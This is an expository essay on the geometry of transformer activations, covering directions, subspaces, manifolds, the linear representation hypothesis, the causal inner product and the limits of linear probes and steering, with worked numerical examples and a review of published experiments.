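# The geometry of transformer representations and its use in analysing and steering models

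## Activations, directions, subspaces and manifolds

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so we can measure the distance and angle between two activations and describe the shape of a large collection of them.

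Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, study the shape that a model's activations form partly to find out how the model represents things like months, numbers or the truth of a statement. They also use this shape to change the model's behaviour, by moving an activation while the model runs. Most of the mathematics is undergraduate linear algebra, plus a little about curved surfaces.

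### One token through a transformer

Suppose the latest token in a text is "Barack". The model looks up a learned vector for that token, its embedding, and this vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, several attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, so one layer's update is

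$$y = x + \sum_h a_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = y + m(y),$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m(y)$ that of the feed-forward network. No step overwrites the vector. At any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. For position $i$, a head multiplies the stream at each position $j \le i$ by a matrix to get $v_j = W_V x_j$, takes a weighted average $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at each $j$. A head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering.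 The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Before each of these parts reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length (some versions first subtract the mean of its entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because everything except the rescaling can be merged into the neighbouring weights. But the rescaling matters for interventions, as the worked example below shows.

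After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Multiplying the embedding of "Barack" by the unembedding, skipping every layer, already gives "Obama" a high score, because this direct path mostly captures which tokens tend to follow which. The layers add whatever depends on the rest of the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, similarly states that the stream encodes little beyond the current token's identity at the first layer, and that the prediction can be read directly from it at the last.

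The individual entries of the residual stream have no special significance. If we rotated the whole space and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's outputs would be identical. This is a good reason to look for meaning in directions and regions rather than in individual entries.

### Directions and projections

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results, $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, $\|a\|^2$. Dividing out both lengths leaves the cosine similarity,

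$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal ones) and −1 for opposites. Each token's score at the unembedding is a dot product too, between the normalised activation and that token's row of $W_U$.

A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1. The number $x \cdot u$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it, and the vector $(x \cdot u)\,u$ is the projection of $x$ onto $u$. The linear representation hypothesis, discussed in the next section, is roughly the claim that models represent concepts as directions.

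To illustrate these operations in three dimensions, let $x = (3, 1, 2)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The reading along $u$ is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$, and the projection is $2.6u = (1.56, 2.08, 0)$. Subtracting the projection from $x$ removes only the $u$ component. Adding $5u = (3, 4, 0)$ to the result then sets the reading to 5. We can also add $5u$ to $x$ without first subtracting the projection.

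| Step | Vector | Reading along $u$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original $x$ | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 3.74 |
| $u$ component removed | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 | 2.69 |
| Removed, then $5u$ added | (4.44, 2.92, 2) | 5 | 5.68 |
| $5u$ added to the original | (6, 5, 2) | 7.6 | 8.06 |

The last row is the simplest form of linear steering, with $5u$ as the steering vector. It adds 5 to the reading for every input, whereas the row above sets the reading to 5. The third coordinate stays at 2 in every row because $u$ has no component along it. But when the vectors are rescaled to length 1, as normalisation in effect does, that coordinate falls from 0.53 in the first row to 0.25 in the last. A large enough steering vector therefore shrinks the components orthogonal to it that the next layer receives.

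### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

Two directions chosen at random in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas in three dimensions they can easily lie 40 degrees apart. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along one unit vector, that vector's cosine with a second, random unit vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages $1/d$. *ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) derives the whole distribution of the cosine, which has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and hence a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation is 0.58 for $d = 3$ and $1/64$, or about 0.016, for $d = 4{,}096$, where roughly 95% of random pairs lie within two degrees of a right angle.

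Large collections of random directions are also nearly orthogonal, so a high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. An exercise in the graduate textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) bounds all the dot products among $n$ random points in a ball by $\sqrt{7\ln n}/\sqrt{d-1}$, with high probability. For 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is about 0.14 and covers all five billion pairs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the exact limiting behaviour of the angles, including the smallest and largest.

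Two arbitrary vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero between two concept directions is a less impressive finding than it may look. Even a cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations from what chance would give in 4,096 dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where researchers reported that the vectors of unrelated concepts are orthogonal under a specially chosen inner product, and critics then pointed out that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too.

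The baseline of 0.016 assumes that vectors spread evenly over all the dimensions, but vectors in real models don't. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the token embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. If a set of vectors effectively occupies 100 dimensions, the cosines that arise by chance have a standard deviation of 0.1. A fair baseline therefore uses random vectors with the same spread as the real ones.

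### Subspaces and principal component analysis

A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by scaling and adding a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of $x$ onto it is $VV^\top x$. Removing this projection from $x$ leaves $x - VV^\top x$.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find a subspace that suits a set of activations. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ from each of the $n$ activations, forms the covariance matrix, and looks for the $k$ orthogonal directions along which the data vary most:

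$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top, \qquad \max_{V^\top V = I}\ \operatorname{Tr}(V^\top \Sigma V).$$

The $k$ directions that capture the most variance are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Bandeira and colleagues show that these directions also give the flat surface with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Many pictures of activation space are plots of the top two or three PCA components.

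Such plots need careful reading because noise alone can look like low-dimensional structure. Bandeira and colleagues draw 1,000 points in 500 dimensions from pure noise with variance 1 in every direction. In theory, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9, even though no direction is special. They then add a real direction with extra variance. When the variance along it is 2.5 times the noise variance, its eigenvalue stands out clearly from the others, but at 1.5 times it leaves no visible trace. The same problems arise in a study with a few thousand prompts and a few thousand dimensions. Even a real component only shows where activations vary, and the model's later layers may be sensitive to other directions.

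### Manifolds

A manifold of dimension $d$ is a space, possibly curved, that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space near each of its points. Thordsen and Schubert give the example of the curve $(x, \sin x)$, which lies in a plane but is a one-dimensional manifold because very short pieces of it are nearly straight. A circle is also one-dimensional, while the disc inside it is two-dimensional. A figure eight is not a manifold because no single line approximates it at the crossing point.

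The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best approximates the manifold near that point, just as a derivative gives the line that best approximates a graph. The tangent space to the unit circle at $(\cos t, \sin t)$ is the line in the direction $(-\sin t, \cos t)$, which turns as $t$ changes. Curvature measures how fast the tangent space turns. If it never turns, the manifold lies inside a flat subspace (possibly one shifted away from the origin), and linear methods lose nothing by treating it as flat.

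Distance depends on whether one has to stay on the manifold. A path $\gamma(t)$ from $t=a$ to $t=b$ has length

$$L(\gamma) = \int_a^b \|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt,$$

and the shortest path within the manifold between two points is a geodesic. Opposite points of the unit circle are 2 apart in a straight line and $\pi \approx 3.14$ apart along the circle. Halfway along the straight line is the centre, which is as far from the circle as one can get without leaving the disc. If a model's activations lay on such a circle, linear steering from one side to the other would pass through a region the model never visits by itself. Such points are off-manifold.

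The circle needs two dimensions to contain it, but one number is enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one. Researchers often estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations from the distances between neighbouring points. The TWO-NN method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest, and these ratios tend to get closer to 1 as the intrinsic dimension rises. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions, and reports that the estimate peaks at about 19 to 22 across the layers of each model.

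A single estimate of intrinsic dimension may be unreliable. Thordsen and Schubert give an example of an isolated point for which a distance-based method estimates almost ten dimensions and their own angle-based method estimates about one, using the same data. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic dimension from the rank of the covariance matrix and the number of factors in a statistical model, which need not agree. It also considers whether a measured dimension stays the same under a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Angles raise the same problem. Rotating the residual stream preserves them, but one could also stretch it along some axis and undo the stretch in every matrix that reads it. Normalisation aside, the model's outputs would be the same but the cosines would differ.

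### Word-vector analogies

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network, an earlier type of language model. Each word had one fixed vector, whatever its context. They found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen", as if a constant offset separated male words from female ones. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", their method computes $x_b - x_a + x_c$ and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The method correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right.

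*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) built word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other, and reached 75% on the 19,544 analogy questions of the Google test. That test covers few relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. The paper's own GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. A follow-up, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), reported GloVe's BATS accuracy by type of relation: about 60% for inflections such as plurals and past tenses, 32% for facts about the world, and around 10% each for word formation (like "bake" and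 "baker") and for relations such as synonymy.

Even the successes partly reflect how the test works. The standard method excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, noted that if "scream" and "screaming" are already close together, the nearest permitted word may be right even when the offsets are inconsistent. Drozd and colleagues report that in Linzen's experiments, accuracy dropped to zero when the question's own words were allowed as answers, and that for plurals, ignoring the offset and choosing the third word's nearest neighbour gave 70% accuracy. So although the king and queen example is real, it is a poor guide to how relations in general look in these spaces.

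Drozd and colleagues also found the opposite kind of error, in which a single offset fails to recover information that the vectors contain. They trained a classifier to recognise the right class of answer (capitals, for example) and combined its output with similarity to the question word. On word formation, this raised the accuracy of one set of vectors from 11% to 46%.

### Readable and used

A probe is a classifier trained to read a concept from activations. The simplest kind computes $w \cdot x + b$ and checks whether the result is positive. If a probe does well on new inputs, the concept is readable, meaning that the activations contain information about it in a form simple enough for the probe to extract. This does not show that the model uses that information.

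The worked example shows how a probe can read a concept from a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose that $x \cdot u$ tracks some concept perfectly, and that everything downstream of $x$ depends only on its third coordinate. A probe along $u$ would score 100%, but removing the $u$ component changes the vector from (3, 1, 2) to (1.44, −1.08, 2) and leaves the output unchanged. This can easily happen in real activations, because a concept may correlate with something else that the model does use, or may be left over from an earlier layer's computation. To show that the model uses a direction, one has to intervene by changing the activation during a forward pass and observing the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two claims as measurement and intervention versions of the linear representation hypothesis.

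*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a small demonstration of both steps. Goodfire trained a network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley from the current image and a push to the left or right. The activations formed a curved string when plotted by the car's position, with neighbouring positions next to each other, so position could be read from the activations. Goodfire then fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved an activation along it, and in the predicted images the car travelled smoothly up and down the hill. When the activation was instead moved in a straight line between two positions, the images became garbled in places, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated spot where the line crossed the string.

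This toy network represents only one physical quantity and is much simpler than a language model, but it shows that an intervention can fail because of the path it takes, even when the model represents and uses the concept. A strong enough intervention may also mislead in the opposite way, by changing the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Researchers have had to design stricter causal tests to rule this out.

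## Concepts as directions

The constant offset between male and female words suggested that one direction might encode gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general and to the activations of modern models. Researchers use the name for several claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

### Versions of the hypothesis

The best-known form of the linear representation hypothesis, from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be almost any property that someone tries to read or change, from the language of a text to the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues found two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 in 2025.

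The 2022 statement does not specify whether it covers every feature or only some. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong form, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence that the rest are linear.

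A network may also have knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with chess. A chess program probably needs some representation of the board, but its knowledge of how a knight moves could be spread over many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction for the rule itself. The strong form also has more direct counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

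Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three senses in which a concept can be linear. In the subspace sense, all pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", differ along the same line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues proved that the three senses are closely related at the model's last layer.

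### Probe vectors and steering vectors

Let $\lambda$ be the normalised activation after the last layer and $\gamma(y)$ the row of the unembedding matrix for word $y$, so that the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$. When we compare two words, the normalising sum cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

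Suppose the subspace form holds for gender, so that every such difference is a positive multiple $\alpha$ of one vector $u_W$, where $\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair. The log-odds are then $\alpha\,\lambda\cdot u_W$, and $u_W$ is a linear probe for whether the next word will be the female one.

Steering takes a second vector, $s_W$. Adding $c\,s_W$ to $\lambda$ changes the log-odds for gender by $\alpha c\,(s_W\cdot u_W)$. It also changes the log-odds for any other concept $Z$ by an amount proportional to $s_W\cdot u_Z$. To change gender alone, we need

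$$s_W\cdot u_W>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_W\cdot u_Z=0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word can't make both changes.

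The probe vector $u_W$ meets these conditions only if it happens to be perpendicular to the other concepts' probe vectors. A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let

$$\gamma(\text{king})=(-2,-1),\quad \gamma(\text{queen})=(0,-1),\quad \gamma(\text{roi})=(0,1),\quad \gamma(\text{reine})=(2,1).$$

The gender difference is $(2,0)$ in both languages, and the language difference is $(2,2)$ for both genders. The subspace form therefore holds exactly for both concepts, but their directions are only 45 degrees apart. Starting from $\lambda=(0,0)$, where all four words are equally likely, we can add either a vector along the gender difference or a different vector that meets both conditions.

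| Added to $\lambda$ | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| (1, 0), the probe direction | 1.4% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 77.6% |
| (1, −1) | 6.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 44.0% |

Both vectors raise the probability of a female word to 88%. The first also raises the probability of a French word to 88%, while the second leaves it at 50%.

### The causal inner product

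The ordinary dot product need not make separable concepts perpendicular. As with stretching the residual stream, the softmax probabilities stay the same if we replace every $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)+\beta$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$ and fixed vector $\beta$, so training can't determine the angles between unembedding vectors.

Park and colleagues therefore look for another inner product, $\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top M b$, in which $M$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix and $u_W^\top M u_Z=0$ for all separable pairs. If such a matrix exists, we can set

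$$s_W = M u_W,$$

and both steering conditions follow, since $s_W\cdot u_Z=u_W^\top M u_Z=0$ and $s_W\cdot u_W=u_W^\top M u_W>0$. So the matrix that makes separable concepts perpendicular also converts probe vectors into steering vectors.

Finding $M$ directly would require the vectors of very many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the readings along $s_W$ and $s_Z$ are uncorrelated when $W$ and $Z$ are separable. For example, knowing that a random word is French barely helps us predict its gender. The derivation then takes three steps.

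Take $d$ mutually separable concepts, where $d$ is the dimension of the space, scale their vectors so that $u_W^\top M u_W=1$, and make them the columns of a matrix $G$. Perpendicularity under the new inner product means that

$$G^\top M G=I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M^{-1}=GG^\top.$$

The steering vectors are the columns of $MG$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, the uncorrelated readings give

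$$(MG)^\top\,\Sigma\,(MG)=D^{-1}$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. Because $(MG)^\top=G^{-1}$, this rearranges to $\Sigma=GD^{-1}G^\top$. If $D$ is the identity, then $\Sigma=GG^\top=M^{-1}$, and the causal inner product is

$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b.$$

Setting $D=I$ means assuming that readings along every concept vary equally across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing $D$.

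In the four-word example,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the gender difference $(2,0)$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $(2,-2)$, which is parallel to the vector that worked in the table. The causal inner product of the gender and language differences is $(2,-2)\cdot(2,2)=0$. Whitening multiplies all the unembeddings by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction. The ordinary dot product of the whitened vectors equals the causal inner product of the original ones.

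### Tests on word pairs

Park and colleagues tested the construction on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations. They used 27 concepts: 22 from the BATS analogy set, four translations between languages, and one contrast between common words and rarer synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the differences of all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed in the same direction as the average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, it aligned with the average much more strongly than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Some concepts had few word pairs, with 11 for gender and four for pronouns and their possessives.

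The directions also worked as probes on ordinary text. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from 35 word pairs separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not. To test interventions, Park and colleagues used 15 prompts that Llama 2 would normally continue with "king". After "Long live the", adding the gender steering vector at strength 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word at 0.4 was "woman".

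These interventions are a weaker test than they appear, because they act after the last layer, where no later computation can respond to the change. For any given pair of words, they shift the log-odds by the same amount in every context. The experiment therefore tests how the unembedding vectors are arranged, but not how earlier layers use gender.

Most pairs of separable concepts had causal inner products near zero. In Llama 2 the ordinary dot product gave similar results, but in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product showed this pattern. Related concepts, such as the various verb endings, had clearly non-zero products. I discuss below how much we can conclude from the near-zero values.

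Because the method relies on word pairs, it can handle only some concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and rank in a deck of cards as well as in gender. Truthfulness has no word pair, since no single word in "The earth is flat" makes it untrue. They instead run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract the activations within each pair, rescale the differences to a common length and add them up. This works at any layer, but it lacks the original method's proof that separable concepts stay unchanged.

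### Animals and mammals

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, and "animal" also contains narrower concepts such as "mammal" and "bird". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to such cases by treating a concept as a set of words, so that the words for mammals are a subset of the words for animals.

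They also strengthened the definition of steering. Adding the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ should make animal words more likely without favouring some animals over others. After whitening, every animal word must have the same dot product with this vector, because if "cat" had a larger dot product than "dog", adding the vector would raise the probability of "cat" relative to "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Each concept vector then has a definite length as well as a direction, so it makes sense to add and subtract concept vectors.

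The main prediction is

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0.$$

The difference in brackets distinguishes mammals from animals in general, and adding the animal vector should not affect it. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part. If the animal vector were (2, 0, 0), the mammal vector could be (2, 1, 0) and the bird vector (2, 0, 1). Mammal and bird would then have a cosine of 0.8, because they share the animal part. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a triangle or a higher-dimensional polytope with one corner per value.

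Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma and Llama 3 models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words. The remaining words projected close to the tip of the vector, while random words projected close to zero. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also projected close to zero. Words for one concept therefore share a component, including words that weren't used to estimate it.

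They also measured how adding a vector for a broad contrast changes the log-odds between pairs of words, including pairs from a narrower contrast, whose log-odds should stay the same.

| Vector added | Change for the broad contrast | Narrower contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
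| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average change in the narrower contrasts is close to zero, as the theory requires. But the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across word pairs, and a change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Adding the animal vector therefore barely changes the odds between mammals and reptiles on average, but it shifts many individual pairs.

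### Random concepts after whitening

Whitening spreads the vocabulary evenly over all dimensions, and under that condition unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the code from the hierarchy paper on categories that shouldn't have the predicted structure. One set grouped words for emotions, and another had five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. The plots looked much like those for animals, as did plots of the animal categories made with random numbers in place of the trained unembedding matrix.

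A six-word example explains why. Suppose whitening makes the vectors of the words a, b, c, d, e and f exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Invent a concept "blegg" that covers a, b and c, and a narrower concept "lant" that covers only a. If each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{lant}}=\tfrac13,\qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{blegg}}=\tfrac13,$$

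and the predicted relation holds exactly, though neither concept means anything. (Golechha and colleagues write the sum instead of the average, for which the relation fails.) The same is true of any two nested sets of words. Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the word vectors perpendicular, but in thousands of dimensions most of them come close.

This objection considerably weakens the earlier result about separable concepts, because unrelated or meaningless concepts would also produce near-zero inner products. It does not affect the finding that word pairs for one concept point in the same direction, since random pairs did not. The polytopes are also weak evidence, because almost any small set of points in a high-dimensional space forms the corners of a polytope.

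Park replied that the critics' plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With such a vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and their difference was 0.68, far from perpendicular. The theory predicts a mildly positive cosine between joy and sadness, since both vectors should contain a common emotion part.

In control experiments, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings and found that child concepts still satisfied the predicted relation, which confirms that nested word lists can produce it without any shared meaning. They then estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real unembeddings but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This difference is modest, but it is the best evidence that meaning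 contributes to the relation.

Another of their controls replaced each parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a child vector and a random parent vector are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference is $-1/\sqrt2\approx-0.71$. The control does show that near-perpendicular vectors alone don't explain the original result, since they would give −0.71 instead of 0, but nested word lists could still explain it.

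*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested the theory on different material, and the results went against it. The paper applied the same kind of estimator to activations from texts about 32 mathematical structures, using two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Across 120 pairs of a concept and its parent, a broader concept that contains it, the cosine that the theory predicts to be 0 was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 when parents were chosen at random. If the vectors are equally long, these values imply a cosine of only about 0.1 between a concept and its true parent. The mammal pattern therefore doesn't hold for every hierarchy or everywhere in a model.

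*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports a looser account of how concept hierarchies are represented, one that doesn't require exact perpendicularity. In its analysis of WordNet, earlier principal components separate broad branches and later ones separate finer branches, both in simple word vectors and in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also handles multi-word concepts, including relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. It fits a linear map from the narrower concept's activation at an earlier layer to the broader concept's activation at a later one.

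### Board states, places, dates and truth

The theory above concerns the last layer, but most experiments on linear concepts train probes on middle layers, where the results tend to be clearest. In an influential 2023 experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the state of the board from the activations of a small GPT model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached about 99%.

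The difference between the two questions matters for a linear probe. Let $c$ be +1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one, and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A stone is "mine" when $m=cp$ equals +1. If the model encodes $m$ and $p$ along two directions, the colour is their product, $c=mp$. When all four combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common, no weighted sum of the two correlates with $c$. A linear probe restricted to these two directions could then do no better than guess the colour, even though the activations contain the colour of every stone.

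Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models to recover the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, with accuracy levelling off around the middle layers. Such a probe computes each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. With 4,096 weights, it can fit almost any labels on a few thousand examples, so only its accuracy on places it wasn't trained on is informative. High accuracy on those places shows that the coordinates can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

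Researchers find truth directions by recording a model's activations for true and false statements, then either training a linear probe on them or subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Marks and Tegmark reported that the two groups of activations are linearly separable, most clearly at intermediate layers. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues studied truthfulness alongside hallucination, sycophancy, refusal, persuasion and pessimism. In a 28-layer model, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15.

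A truth probe can learn something that merely correlates with truth, a problem an Othello probe mostly avoids, because we can't enumerate the situations in which a statement may be true. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender as well. Similarly, if the true statements in a dataset are also the more familiar ones, a probe may learn familiarity. Testing it on new statements from the same dataset won't expose the mistake, but testing it on unfamiliar truths and familiar falsehoods would. The equivalent test for a deception probe uses a setting where the model has a reason to mislead that was absent from the training examples. There is also evidence that the best direction for detecting truth is a poor one for steering. Nguyen and Leng cite an earlier experiment on truthfulness in which steering along probe directions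 worked significantly worse than steering along differences between average activations.

### Making the hypothesis testable

In the Othello work, researchers may have first chosen the wrong feature and then found the one the model uses, or they may have changed the question after the answer came out badly. The weak form of the hypothesis gives no way to decide between these interpretations, because it is only that some features are linear. Whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weak form, which most papers rely on, can't be refuted and is hardly a hypothesis.

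Their remedy is to tie each claim to a model $M$, a location $l$ in it, a feature $f$ and a dataset $\mathcal D$. Let $h_l(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ and $y_f(x)$ the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h_l(x)+b,\;y_f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a stated tolerance. For a classifier, the loss can simply be the error rate. A further claim, that the model uses the representation, requires a specified intervention on $h_l(x)$ to produce the corresponding change in the output. Under this definition, with a tolerance of 5% error, "black or white" fails in the Othello model and "mine or yours" passes. Both results stand, and neither rescues the other.

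This makes the claim refutable, provided researchers fix the feature and tolerance before they see the results. It does less to show that a concept is a direction. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle would pass, because each day is a corner of a heptagon and a linear classifier can separate any corner from the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, distinguishes between features that a model embeds linearly in its activations and features that can be linearly decoded from them. The formula above covers only decoding.

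The definition also doesn't specify a geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Stretching the activation space changes the cosines between vectors but not what a linear probe can decode. The four items that Lee and colleagues list are therefore enough for a claim that a feature is decodable, but a claim that two concepts are perpendicular also needs an inner product and a reason for choosing it.

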